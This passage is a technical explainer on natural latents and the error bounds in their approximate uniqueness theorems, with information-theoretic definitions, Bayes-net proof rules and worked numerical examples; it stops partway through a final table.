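# How tight are the error bounds in uniqueness theorems for approximate natural latents?

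## Natural latents and what an approximate uniqueness theorem says

A natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between two or more parts of the world, and that an observer can work out from each part alone. Temperature is the standard example. Once the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed box is known, the molecules in one region don't help predict those in another, well-separated region, and measuring either region gives the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) set out the idea in *Natural Latents: The Math*, as part of their work on why very different minds might end up with the same concepts.

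The main results about natural latents are uniqueness theorems. Roughly, if two people each find a natural latent over the same parts of the world, their variables must carry the same information. Almost nothing real meets the defining conditions perfectly, so the useful versions of these theorems include an error bound, which limits how much the information can differ based on how far the variables fall short of the conditions. If a latent holds only a few bits, the theorem is useful with a bound of a hundredth of a bit but rules out nothing with a bound of ten bits.

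### Two agents with the same predictions

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) poses the problem using two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob. Each has learned a probabilistic model of the same environment, and the two models assign identical probabilities to every combination of values of two observables, X1 and X2 (even small disagreements in these probabilities can cause problems). The models may still have radically different internal structures, a worry that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous about theories that agree on every testable prediction.

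Each internal variable is a latent Λ, defined formally by a conditional distribution P(Λ|X), which is a rule for drawing a value of Λ given the values of the observables. Alice and Bob already agree on P(X), so each chooses only this rule. Wentworth and Lorell impose one restriction, that each agent's latent must account for all the interaction between X1 and X2, as a modeller would normally want.

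Alice wants a latent that is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X1 itself, which is legitimate because once X1 is held fixed, it has no variation left to correlate with X2. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1. Bob could equally have used X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well. Alice therefore needs a latent that she can compute from either observable alone and that accounts for their interaction. These are the natural latent conditions, and the uniqueness theorem shows that they are also sufficient.

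*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a 2024 post, applies the same argument to a spreadsheet with many columns, where Bob's awkward choice is to use all the columns but one.

### Counting in bits

Every error in this subject is an amount of information, so a few definitions are unavoidable.

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a fair die has about 2.58. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average number of bits needed to specify Y for someone who already knows X, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is how much knowing X reduces the average number of bits needed to specify Y. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the same reduction for someone who already knows Z, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given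 Z.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same variables:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) measures, in bits, how much worse Q is than P on average at predicting or encoding data drawn from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same.

Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions as Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows run into each variable from the variables it directly depends on. A diagram of this sort amounts to a formula for the joint distribution, with one factor per variable. The factorization error of a diagram is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one that formula gives. For mediation, the requirement that Λ account for all the dependence between the observables, arrows run from Λ to X1 and from Λ to X2, and the error is

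ε_med = D_KL( P(Λ,X1,X2) ‖ P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ) ) = I(X1;X2|Λ).

So the mediation error is the number of bits that X1 still gives about X2 after an observer has learned Λ.

### Redundancy in two versions

The other condition, redundancy, requires each observable to suffice for the latent. There are two ways to make this precise, and the difference between them recurs throughout the literature.

The stochastic version requires I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) to be small. Someone who has seen either variable may still be unsure about Λ, but seeing the other would barely help. The deterministic version requires H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) to be small, so seeing either variable leaves little uncertainty about Λ. X2 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ than remains after seeing X1, so I(Λ;X2|X1) is never larger than H(Λ|X1). Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one, with errors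 no larger.

The reverse fails, and a die is enough to show it. Let Λ be the temperature of the gas, and suppose Alice rolls a die in another building and appends the result D to her latent. The mediation error stays where it was, because D has no bearing on the gas. The stochastic redundancy error does not move either:

I(Λ,D; X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(D; X2|X1,Λ) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + 0.

But H(Λ,D|X1) = H(Λ|X1) + 2.58 bits, because the gas gives no information about the roll D. The enlarged latent is therefore a very poor deterministic natural latent, even though it is as good a stochastic one as the original. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with a coin flip in the March 2025 draft of their paper, which still used the stochastic conditions.

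Temperature has a less visible source of noise, because it is a real number with infinitely many digits and no finite region of gas determines all of them. The deterministic conditions therefore only make sense for a rounded temperature. The 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* adds a similar qualification to its example of a die of unknown bias rolled in two batches of 1000, where either batch determines the bias "to reasonable precision". Coarser rounding lowers H(Λ|X1), but the discarded digits may have accounted for some of the dependence between the observables, in which case the mediation error rises.

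With more than two observables, the redundancy condition can be weak or strong. Under weak redundancy, leaving out any one observable loses almost no information about the latent. Under strong redundancy, any single observable is enough by itself. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) illustrates weak redundancy with a biased die, where 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as 1000. It illustrates strong redundancy with a thermometer, which gives the same reading anywhere in a bucket of still water.

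The gap between the weak and strong redundancy errors can be large. The same post has a test case with 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, where the noise has half the standard deviation of the quantity itself. The weak error is 0.03 bits because 23 measurements are nearly as informative as 24, while the strong error is 2.14 bits because a single measurement is far less informative. With only two observables, the two errors are the same, because leaving out one observable is the same as keeping a single one.

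### The exact case

If all the errors are zero, the joint distribution of X1 and X2 must have a particular shape, which is easiest to see in a table with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. The table below follows an example in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information* (Banerjee, 2015). For now, we take δ to be zero.

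| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | (1−δ)/8 | (1−δ)/8 | δ/8 | δ/8 |
| X1 = 2 | (1−δ)/8 | (1−δ)/8 | δ/8 | δ/8 |
| X1 = 3 | δ/8 | δ/8 | (1−δ)/8 | (1−δ)/8 |
| X1 = 4 | δ/8 | δ/8 | (1−δ)/8 | (1−δ)/8 |

Zero stochastic redundancy error means that the distribution of Λ given both observables equals its distribution given X1 alone and its distribution given X2 alone. So any two cells with positive probability in the same row or the same column must share the same distribution of Λ. Cells linked by a chain of such pairs form a block. They all share one distribution of Λ, so any variation in Λ within a block is noise that does not depend on which cell occurs. At δ = 0, the table has two blocks, top left and bottom right.

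The mediation condition requires Λ to determine which block the world is in. X1 and X2 each reveal the block, so if Λ left any doubt about it, X1 would still help to predict X2 given Λ, and the mediation error would not be zero. X1 and X2 must also be independent within each block. Any exact natural latent is therefore the block label, possibly with some added noise that is independent of X, which is the exact form of the uniqueness theorem.

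Information theorists had found this structure decades earlier. Gács and Körner showed in 1973 how much common randomness two parties can extract from correlated sources, and *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) restates their result in terms of I(X;Z|Y), I(Y;Z|X) and I(X;Y|Z). If Z is the latent, the first two are the stochastic redundancy errors and the third is the mediation error. All three can be zero only if the joint distribution of X and Y splits into blocks within which X and Y are independent. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same structure as a deterministic constraint, where f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1 and the observables are independent given that shared value.

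This arrangement is fragile. If δ in the table is any positive number, however small, every cell has positive probability, the two blocks merge into one, and the block label is constant. Gács and Körner's measure of common information, which is the entropy of the label, then drops from 1 bit to 0, as Banerjee points out. Exact natural latents require some combinations to be impossible, and with noisy measurements combinations are rarely strictly impossible. The discussion under the 2023 post again uses a gas as the example. If one small region gives an estimate of 10°C, a reading of 20°C from another region would have to have probability zero.

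But for small δ the two observables still share something. Let Λ be the half of the table, upper or lower, in which X1 falls. At δ = 0.01, the mediation error of Λ is exactly zero, H(Λ|X1) is zero, and H(Λ|X2) is about 0.08 bits, so Λ is a natural latent for all practical purposes. The half in which X2 falls, left or right, is just as good. The two halves are different variables, but guessing one from the other fails only 1% of the time. An approximate uniqueness theorem has to cover cases like this, which make up nearly all cases of interest.

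The theorems compare given natural latents but don't guarantee that one exists. For example, according to the 2023 post, two single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good approximate natural latent, because one flip is far too little data to estimate the bias that connects them.

### What uniqueness amounts to

From here on, Λ is the mediator and Λ′ is the redundant latent that the theorem compares with it. In the 2023 post's analogy, Λ is a pipe between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is something an observer can find at both ends. If the pipe is the only connection, Λ′ must have passed through it, so an observer can recover Λ′ from Λ. When both latents are natural, each can play either role, so the argument works in both directions.

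"Recover" can mean two things, and the theorems divide accordingly.

One kind of theorem bounds I(Λ′;X|Λ), the information that Λ′ still gives about the observables X to someone who knows Λ. If this is small, and also small with Λ and Λ′ swapped, Alice's and Bob's latents are interchangeable for predicting X. This is the natural claim for stochastic latents because irrelevant noise doesn't affect it. The 2023 post gives the example of a latent that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day in 2033, which by this measure matches the bias alone perfectly. The claim requires that the two latents be related only through X. Alice can ensure this by resampling, which means replacing her latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given the observables.

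The other kind bounds H(Λ′|Λ) and H(Λ|Λ′). If both are small, each latent nearly fixes the other, and Alice and Bob have something close to a dictionary between their concepts. This is the stronger claim. The exact relation is

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X),

and the last term is at most H(Λ′|X), the noise in Λ′ that the observables do not settle. For latents that X nearly determines, the two claims almost coincide. For noisy latents they come apart completely. If Alice and Bob both use the block label at δ = 0 and each appends a private die roll, I(Λ′;X|Λ) is zero while H(Λ′|Λ) is 2.58 bits.

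### Three kinds of looseness

The bounds are weighted sums of errors. For the deterministic theorem with two observables, Wentworth and Lorell give H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red is the larger of H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2). Such a bound could be loose in three senses, which need different remedies.

The constant in the bound may be larger than necessary. A bound is worst-case tight if some distribution meets it with equality, and then nobody can lower the constant without adding assumptions. If no distribution comes close to the bound, a better proof may lower the constant.

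A bound that is tight in the worst case can also be much larger than the true value for a particular distribution, and this difference is the slack. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias Λ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coin is flipped in two batches of 1000, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch, in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, so the theorem gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate, instead of counting the larger one twice, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is lower still, about 0.04 bits on a normal approximation, because the bias predicts the first batch better than another finite batch can.

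Finally, the bound may grow with the number of observables. In the general theorem of 2023, the errors add up across observables, and the post calls the result "somewhat unimpressive" for that reason. A thousand die rolls give a thousand redundancy conditions, so even a tiny error in each can add up to a bound too large to be useful. Wentworth and Lorell usually avoid this by bundling the rolls, treating the first 500 as X1 and the last 500 as X2. The die's bias is still an approximate natural latent over the two bundles, so the bound for two observables applies.

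## The 2023 rules for combining errors across diagrams

A proof of a uniqueness theorem derives a new diagram from several that hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) give a small set of rules for such proofs in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*. Their main purpose was to prove the central theorem of their 2023 post on natural latents, a theorem that covers any number of observables. Each rule turns one or more diagrams into another, with a known amount of error in bits. Adding up these amounts along a proof gives the theorem's error bound, so any looseness in the bound comes from the rules or from how the proof combines them.

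A Bayes net usually defines a distribution. Here the distribution is given, and a diagram is a claim about which conditional independencies hold in it, represented by the missing arrows. An arrow from X1 to X2 allows dependence but doesn't require it, so mutually independent variables satisfy every diagram.

The older tools for this kind of argument are the graphoid axioms, a short list of inference rules for conditional independence. One reader who used them to reprove the natural latents theorem from memory took two or three days and got a weaker bound.

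### One term per variable

Most of the proofs rest on one decomposition. Put the variables in an order in which every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one. The factorization error of the diagram then splits into a sum with one term per variable:

D_KL( P(X) ‖ ∏ P(Xi | parents of Xi) ) = Σ I(Xi ; earlier variables | parents of Xi).

Any distribution P(X) can be written as a product of factors P(Xi | all earlier variables). The diagram's product instead uses the factors P(Xi | parents of Xi). The logarithm of the ratio between the two products is a sum with one term per variable, and the average of each term is a conditional mutual information. This is the number of bits that the earlier variables add about Xi once its parents are known. It is zero for a variable with an arrow from every earlier variable.

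### Rerooting a chain

A chain is a diagram such as X1→X2→X3, in which only neighbours depend on each other directly. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it with an assembly line, where Xi is the state of a widget after step i and faults at one step can cause further faults at the next. The obvious diagram starts at step 1, but a simulation could also sample the state after step 3 first, then work back to steps 2 and 1 and forward to step 4. Those arrows no longer match the physical causes, but the joint distribution is the same.

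With three variables, the possible roots give these products:

- Root X1: P(X1) P(X2|X1) P(X3|X2)
- Root X2: P(X2) P(X1|X2) P(X3|X2)
- Root X3: P(X3) P(X2|X3) P(X1|X2)

Whichever variable is the root, the chain over X1, X2 and X3 factors as P(X1,X2) P(X2,X3) / P(X2). The KL error compares P with this same function each time, so it is I(X1;X3|X2) for every root. In a longer chain, moving the root one step replaces P(Xk) P(Xk+1|Xk) with P(Xk+1) P(Xk|Xk+1), and both equal P(Xk,Xk+1). Rerooting therefore doesn't change the error, and the same argument works for any tree.

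Rerooting does change how the error is split between variables. With the root at X1, the whole error is in the term for X3, and with the root at X3, it is in the term for X1. A proof that tracks errors variable by variable has to recompute the split after rerooting.

### The Frankenstein rule

The Frankenstein rule builds a new diagram from parts of old ones. If a distribution approximately satisfies several diagrams over the same variables, and a single ordering of the variables is consistent with the arrows in all of them, then the prover can take each variable's incoming arrows from any one of the diagrams.

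For the proof, let d(i,j) be the term for variable Xi in diagram j, with all terms computed in the shared order. A term depends only on that variable's parents, so it comes across unchanged when the new diagram copies those parents. If Xi takes its parents from diagram σ(i), the error of the new diagram is exactly

Σ_i d(i, σ(i)).

This is the fine-grained version of the rule, and it loses nothing if the individual terms are known. Often a proof has only the total error εj of each diagram. The simple version then adds in all the unused terms, which are never negative:

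Σ_i d(i, σ(i)) ≤ Σ_i Σ_j d(i,j) = Σ_j εj.

An example with three warning lights shows the difference. A shared fault turns on all three in one reading out of a thousand, and otherwise they are all off. Each light has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, and the state of any one light determines the states of the others. Each of three diagrams isolates a different light and joins the other two with an arrow. In the order X1, X2, X3, their errors in bits split as follows.

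| Term | X1 isolated | X2 isolated | X3 isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.0114 | 0.0114 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0114 |
| Total | 0.0114 | 0.0114 | 0.0114 |

Each light has no arrows in the diagram that isolates it, so taking each light's arrows from that diagram produces a new diagram in which all three are independent. The simple rule adds the three diagrams' total errors and gives 0.034 bits. The fine-grained rule uses only the X2 term from the diagram that isolates X2 and the X3 term from the diagram that isolates X3, which gives 0.023 bits, the true error. Wentworth and Lorell list this use separately as the joint independence rule. It also works conditionally on another variable, as in a mediation condition with many observables.

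They describe the simple bound as only "mildly looser", with the difference growing as the number of diagrams rises. The difference can become large. If twenty diagrams all omit the same arrow, and each omission adds 0.01 bits of error, the simple bound includes 0.2 bits for an arrow that the combined diagram omits only once.

### Factorization transfer

The transfer rule brings in a second distribution, Q. If Q satisfies a diagram G exactly and D_KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies G to within ε. Let P_G be the distribution that G gives when every factor comes from P itself, so that D_KL(P‖P_G) is the factorization error. The proof uses the identity

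D_KL(P‖Q) = D_KL(P‖P_G) + Σ E[ D_KL( P(Xi|parents) ‖ Q(Xi|parents) ) ].

The sum on the right measures how far Q's conditional probabilities are from P's. It cannot be negative, so dropping it gives the rule. The rule means that P_G is the closest distribution to P among those that fit the diagram exactly.

The dropped sum can equal the entire divergence. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a modeller treats ten independent flips as flips of a fair coin. The divergence is 0.29 bits, so the transfer rule guarantees that the real flips are independent to within 0.29 bits. But the real flips are exactly independent, and all of the divergence comes from the modeller assuming the wrong bias.

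### Stitching across a Markov blanket

Stitching joins diagrams that cover different variables. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, one diagram models a control system and another models its environment, and the two share only the sensors and actuators. Let S be the variables inside the system, W those outside it and B those on the boundary. The rule requires S and W to be nearly independent given B, which makes B an approximate Markov blanket. The error in this approximation is I(S;W|B).

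The two diagrams must also share an ordering, and no boundary variable may have parents from S in the system's diagram and parents from W in the other. In the stitched diagram, each variable in S or W keeps the arrows from its own diagram. A boundary variable takes its arrows from the diagram where it has parents outside B, or from either diagram if it has no parents outside B. The error is at most the sum of the two diagrams' errors and the blanket error.

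The proof starts from P(S,B) P(W,B) / P(B), whose divergence from P(S,B,W) is the blanket error. Replacing P(S,B) with the system diagram's product adds that diagram's error, and replacing P(W,B) adds the other diagram's error. Each boundary variable now has two factors, one from each diagram, but the stitched diagram uses only one. The product of the spare factors is a distribution R over B. The sum of the three errors equals the stitched diagram's error plus D_KL(P(B)‖R), which the rule omits.

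The dropped divergence is often a double count. If both diagrams treat a sensor and an actuator as independent when they share 0.05 bits, the sum includes those 0.05 bits twice, even though the stitched diagram makes that assumption only once.

The blanket condition rules out three-way interactions. Let S and B be independent fair coin flips, and let W record whether they differ. Any two of these variables are independent, so diagrams without arrows are exact for S and B and for W and B. But any two of the variables determine the third, so the stitched diagram, which also has no arrows, is wrong by one bit, all of it blanket error. In proofs about natural latents, the observables form the boundary between Alice's latent and Bob's, and resampling reduces the blanket error to zero.

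Stitching may follow from the Frankenstein rule. A reader pointed out that a prover can add a missing variable to any diagram without increasing the error by giving it an arrow from every other variable, since its term is then zero. The reader used this to rebuild the post's worked proof with the Frankenstein rule instead of stitching, and sketched an argument that this replacement is always possible.

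### Bookkeeping, and a rule that failed

The bookkeeping rules cover whatever follows from a single diagram, and they add no error. For example, a prover can add an arrow that doesn't create a loop, or merge two variables into one node that inherits their arrows. Another rule uses d-separation, the standard graphical test for whether a diagram implies that two sets of variables are independent given a third. If Y d-separates X from Z in a diagram, the distribution satisfies X←Y→Z with an error no larger than the error for the original diagram.

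The original list also included a false rule, "We can always arbitrarily reorder components in a complete subgraph". A complete subgraph is a group of variables that are all connected to each other. In A→B←C, the variables A and B form such a group, so the rule would allow a prover to reverse the arrow between them and get A←B←C. Suppose A and C are independent fair coin flips, and B records whether they differ. Then A→B←C holds exactly, but A←B←C has an error of one bit, because it requires A and C to be independent given B, and once B is known, each determines the other.

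The mistake was discovered in the comments after a reader, whom the post credits as Oli, used the rule to derive the natural latents theorem without assuming that the two latents are related only through X. Wentworth replied with a counterexample, but a smaller one also works. Let X1, X2 and Λ be independent fair coin flips, and let Λ′ record whether Λ and X1 differ. The mediation error of Λ and both stochastic redundancy errors of Λ′ are zero. The false rule would therefore imply that I(Λ′;X|Λ) is zero, but it is one bit, because Λ and Λ′ together determine X1.

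The corrected rule allows reordering only when no arrows enter the group from outside, and Wentworth noted that this was enough for the post's proof. Verma and Pearl published a criterion in 1990 that settles the general case. A reordering adds no error if it neither creates nor removes a collider, which is a variable with arrows from two others that have no arrow between them.

In October 2024, Wentworth replaced the list with a single theorem. If every distribution that satisfies diagram G1 exactly also satisfies G2 exactly, then any distribution's error on G2 is no larger than its error on G1. In the proof, P_G1 satisfies G1 exactly, so it also satisfies G2. Its divergence from P is P's error on G1, so by the transfer rule P satisfies G2 to within that amount. The false rule fails the theorem's condition because the coin flips satisfy A→B←C but not A←B←C. Wentworth and Lorell restate the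 theorem in their 2025 paper, next to a lemma on attaching a variable that another one determines.

*Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (2021), which comes from outside this research programme, had already proved the d-separation case. If d-separation in a diagram implies an independence, that independence fails by at most the sum of the errors in the independences used to build the diagram. By the decomposition into one term per variable, that sum is the factorization error, so this bound agrees with the bookkeeping rule. Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, gives a simpler proof and a family of cases where the error equals the bound, so the rule's factor of 1 is tight in the worst case.

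Other kinds of premise give looser bounds. When every premise involves all n variables, Kenig's factor can be as large as n/2, and some exact implications have no approximate version. One is the intersection axiom, a graphoid axiom that holds for distributions without zero probabilities. It implies that if every combination of X1 and X2 is possible, a latent with zero stochastic redundancy errors is independent of X, which is why the exact case described earlier is fragile.

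The four-by-four table in the previous section shows why no approximate version exists. At δ = 0.01, the variable recording which half X1 falls in has redundancy errors of zero and 0.08 bits, but it carries one bit about X. As δ shrinks, the errors go to zero while the information stays at one bit, so no fixed multiple of the errors can bound it. Kenig proves the general point with a different strictly positive distribution, and concludes that undirected graphs, whose separation rules depend on this axiom, have no guarantee when their independences are only approximate.

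This failure is good for natural latents, because if the axiom did have an approximate version, noisy measurements could share only latents that carry almost no information. The diagram rules don't lead to the false conclusion either, because the Frankenstein rule lets Λ take its arrow from X1 or from X2 but doesn't let it go without one.

### Where slack enters a proof

Rerooting and the fine-grained Frankenstein rule are equalities, so any slack in a bound must come from other steps. The easiest source to remove is overcounting, which happens when a proof adds the errors of whole diagrams after using only some of their terms, or replaces two unequal errors with twice the larger one. Tracking the error separately for each variable and each condition avoids both problems but makes the formula longer.

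Dropped non-negative terms are harder to recover. The transfer rule drops the mismatch between two sets of conditional probabilities, and stitching drops the divergence left over on the boundary. These terms depend on the distribution, so a general theorem can't subtract them without further assumptions. Each rule can be worst-case tight on its own because the term it drops is zero for some distributions. A theorem that chains tight rules can still be loose, because it is tight only if a single distribution leaves no slack at any step.

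Adding an arrow is a special case of dropping a term. An arrow from A to B lowers the true error by I(A;B | B's existing parents), but the proof keeps the old figure as its bound. If the old diagram was exact, B was already independent of A given its existing parents, so adding the arrow doesn't loosen the bound, although the new diagram is a weaker claim.

The proof for two observables adds an arrow between Λ and Λ′. A reader of the 2023 natural latents post asked whether this was the lossiest step, except perhaps for the final one, which bundles the observables into a single node. In the earlier coin example, where Λ′ is the majority result of the first batch, the bound is 0.12 bits and the true value is about 0.04 bits.

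The proof uses one diagram in which Λ′ depends on X1 and another in which it depends on X2. The arrow loses nothing in the X1 diagram, because X1 already determines Λ′, but it loses I(Λ;Λ′|X2), about 0.02 bits, in the X2 diagram. Bundling discards the mediation error, which is zero for the coin but could be the largest loss with a poor mediator. The remaining 0.058 bits come from counting the larger redundancy error twice, so for the coin, this double counting loses about three times as much as the arrow.

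## The first theorem for two observables

The main results in the 2023 post begin with a theorem for two observables, which Wentworth and Lorell call the simplified fundamental theorem. It applies to stochastic latents and has three conditions:

- Λ mediates between X1 and X2, with error ε_med = I(X1;X2|Λ).
- X1 and X2 give nearly the same information about Λ′. The two errors are r1 = I(Λ′;X2|X1) and r2 = I(Λ′;X1|X2), and ε_red is the larger of them.
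- X separates the two latents, meaning that they depend on each other only through the observables. The error is I(Λ;Λ′|X).

The conclusion is that Λ nearly separates Λ′ from X. As a diagram this is the chain Λ′→Λ→X, and its error is I(Λ′;X|Λ), the information that Λ′ still gives about X to someone who knows Λ. The published bound is

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ 2(ε_med + ε_red + I(Λ;Λ′|X)).

Rerooting the chain gives X→Λ→Λ′, so someone who knows Λ can draw a value of Λ′ at random, without looking at X, and the value will be related to X almost exactly as the real Λ′ is. This is why *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes one latent as a "stochastic function" of the other, which is weaker than a function.

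Suppose Λ is the pressure and temperature of a gas, and Λ′ is a single bit recording whether the temperature is above 50°C. Anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. This is still true if Λ also includes the complete microscopic state of one region. A mediator must include everything the two regions share, though it can include more. The redundant latent can include only information that can be worked out from either region alone.

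The third condition is needed because a latent can be related to X and Λ jointly without being related to either alone. It excludes the previous section's example with three fair coins, where the other errors are zero but I(Λ′;X|Λ) and I(Λ;Λ′|X) are both one bit.

### The diagram proof

The proof first stitches together a diagram with arrows from Λ to X1 and X2 and the chain X2→X1→Λ′, in which X2 adds nothing about Λ′ once X1 is known. The diagrams share only the observables, and the third condition makes the observables a blanket between the latents. The result is X2←Λ→X1→Λ′, with an error of ε_med + r1 + I(Λ;Λ′|X).

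The next step adds an arrow from Λ to Λ′. Λ, X1 and Λ′ are then all connected to each other, and no arrow enters the group from outside, so the corrected reordering rule allows the prover to put Λ′ first. In the reordered diagram, X1 has arrows from both latents, but X2 has an arrow only from Λ. Starting from the chain X1→X2→Λ′ instead swaps the roles of X1 and X2.

Finally, the Frankenstein rule takes X1's arrow from the mirror image and X2's arrow from the first diagram. Neither observable now has an arrow from Λ′, so Λ′ is connected to the observables only through Λ. Bundling X1 and X2 into X gives the chain Λ′→Λ→X. Each diagram has an error of at most ε_med + ε_red + I(Λ;Λ′|X), and the simple version of the Frankenstein rule adds the two bounds, which gives the published factor of two.

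### The same result from the chain rule

The chain rule of mutual information gives a shorter derivation and a better constant. It splits the information that Λ′ gives about X into two steps:

I(Λ′;X|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X2|Λ,X1).

The second term can only grow if Λ moves from the known variables to the ones being learned:

I(Λ′;X2|Λ,X1) ≤ I(Λ′;X2,Λ|X1) = r1 + I(Λ;Λ′|X).

For the first term, ask what X1 shares with Λ′ and X2 together, which is at least what it shares with Λ′ alone:

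I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = ε_med + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2).

The last quantity is the second term again with X1 and X2 swapped, so it is at most r2 + I(Λ;Λ′|X). Adding everything up gives

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ ε_med + r1 + r2 + 2·I(Λ;Λ′|X).

If the two redundancy errors are equal, the new bound differs from the published one only in counting the mediation error once instead of twice. If they are unequal, the new bound is lower still, by the difference between them.

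The published proof contains the better constant for the mediation error too. Just before the bundling step, its diagram requires X1 and X2 to be independent of each other given Λ, and the pair to be independent of Λ′ given Λ. The error of that diagram is exactly I(Λ′;X|Λ) + ε_med. The published bound applies to this sum, so subtracting ε_med from it gives a valid bound on I(Λ′;X|Λ).

The derivation also works when X is only part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to include a further variable Z, such as the rest of the gas between two regions. Z can depend on X in any way, and Λ has to account only for the dependence between X1 and X2. But once either observable is known, the other observable and Z must add little information about Λ′. If r1 and r2 include what Z adds, and the third condition uses X and Z together, the same steps give the same bound on I(Λ′;X,Z|Λ). Λ then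 nearly separates Λ′ from Z as well as from X.

### Resampling given all of X

The third condition is odd to check because it is about a joint distribution that neither agent has. Each agent's model covers only its own latent, so neither model specifies how the two latents are related once X is known.

Wentworth and Lorell fill this gap by resampling, with new random bits for the draw. For Λ′, the rule in the notation of their March 2025 draft is

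P(Λ̃′ = λ′ | X = x, Λ = λ) = P(Λ′ = λ′ | X = x).

The right-hand side doesn't mention λ, so Λ tells an observer who knows X nothing about the new latent Λ̃′, and I(Λ;Λ̃′|X) is zero. The new latent has the same joint distribution with X as the old one, so its mediation and redundancy errors stay the same. Resampling one of the two latents is enough. The bound then becomes

I(Λ̃′;X|Λ) ≤ ε_med + r1 + r2.

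A latent Λ′ that is a function of X doesn't need resampling, because it is constant given X and so shares no information with Λ given X. If X nearly determines Λ′, the information that Λ and Λ′ share given X is small, because I(Λ;Λ′|X) is at most H(Λ′|X).

With resampling in place, the theorem implies that a natural latent is maximal among redundant latents, since it gives nearly all the information about X that any of them gives. It is also minimal among mediators, since any other mediator gives nearly all the information about X that the natural latent gives. Two natural latents must therefore give nearly the same information about X. The bound in each direction combines the mediation error of one latent with the redundancy errors of the other, so the two bounds can be quite different.

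The guarantee applies to the fresh draw, which can differ from the original. In the gas example, the resampled temperature is an estimate from the two regions alone, even if Alice's original latent was the true temperature of the whole box. The third condition can also fail even when Alice and Bob use the same noisy variable. Each latent then reveals the other perfectly, but I(Λ;Λ′|X) is positive. When a reader asked about the missing joint distribution, one of the pair called the construction "still a bit fishy conceptually".

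The randomness of the draw also matters. Suppose the first section's coin is flipped in two batches of 1000, and Alice uses the overall frequency of heads instead of a random draw. The overall frequency and the first batch together determine exactly how many heads came up in the second, so the redundancy error is about 6 bits. Wentworth and Lorell make this point with a die, and say that most subtle mistakes with natural latents come from this source.

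If Alice instead draws a bias at random from its distribution given all 2000 flips, the redundancy error falls to about half a bit. The error stays about the same however long the batches are, because the second batch always doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so removes ½ log₂ 2 = ½ bit of uncertainty. With the true bias as Λ, the bound is therefore about 1 bit, and the true value of I(Λ′;X|Λ) is about half a bit. The 2000 flips give about 4.9 bits of information about the bias. Longer batches increase this total but not the error, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of the total.

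### A noisy bit

A smaller example shows where the bound loses a factor of two. Let B be a fair bit, and let X1 and X2 be copies of it, each wrong independently with probability 0.01. Alice's latent Λ is B itself, and Bob's latent Λ′ is B resampled given X. The copies agree 98.02% of the time, and Λ′ then equals their shared value except about once in 10,000 draws. They disagree the other 1.98% of the time, and Λ′ is then a fair coin toss.

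Write h(p) for the entropy of a bit that takes one of its values with probability p. The mediation error is zero, because the two copies go wrong independently. Λ′ has the same joint distribution with X as B does, so both redundancy errors are

r1 = r2 = H(X2|X1) − H(X2|B) = h(0.0198) − h(0.01) = 0.1403 − 0.0808 = 0.0595 bits.

Resampling makes the third error zero, so the bound is 0.119 bits. The published formula gives the same figure because the mediation error, which it includes twice, is zero.

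For the true value, Λ′ differs from B with probability 0.0101. That is half of 1.98%, plus a small contribution from the cases where the copies agree. Someone who knows B therefore has h(0.0101) = 0.0815 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Learning X as well leaves 0.0213 bits, nearly all of it from the coin toss when the copies disagree. So

I(Λ′;X|Λ) = 0.0815 − 0.0213 = 0.0602 bits,

or about half the bound.

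The bound is too high because both redundancy errors come from the same event, a disagreement between the copies. Someone who has seen X1 learns of the disagreement from X2, and vice versa, and the bound includes the full information gained in each case. For someone who knows B, the information about Λ′ is split between the copies, with X1 giving 0.026 bits and X2 then adding 0.034.

The chain-rule derivation drops three non-negative terms, and restoring them turns the inequality into an equation. In this example, the three terms account for the difference between the two sides of the inequality as follows.

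| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Bound, r1 + r2 | 0.119 |
| Less I(Λ;Λ′\|X1) | 0.025 |
| Less I(Λ;Λ′\|X2) | 0.025 |
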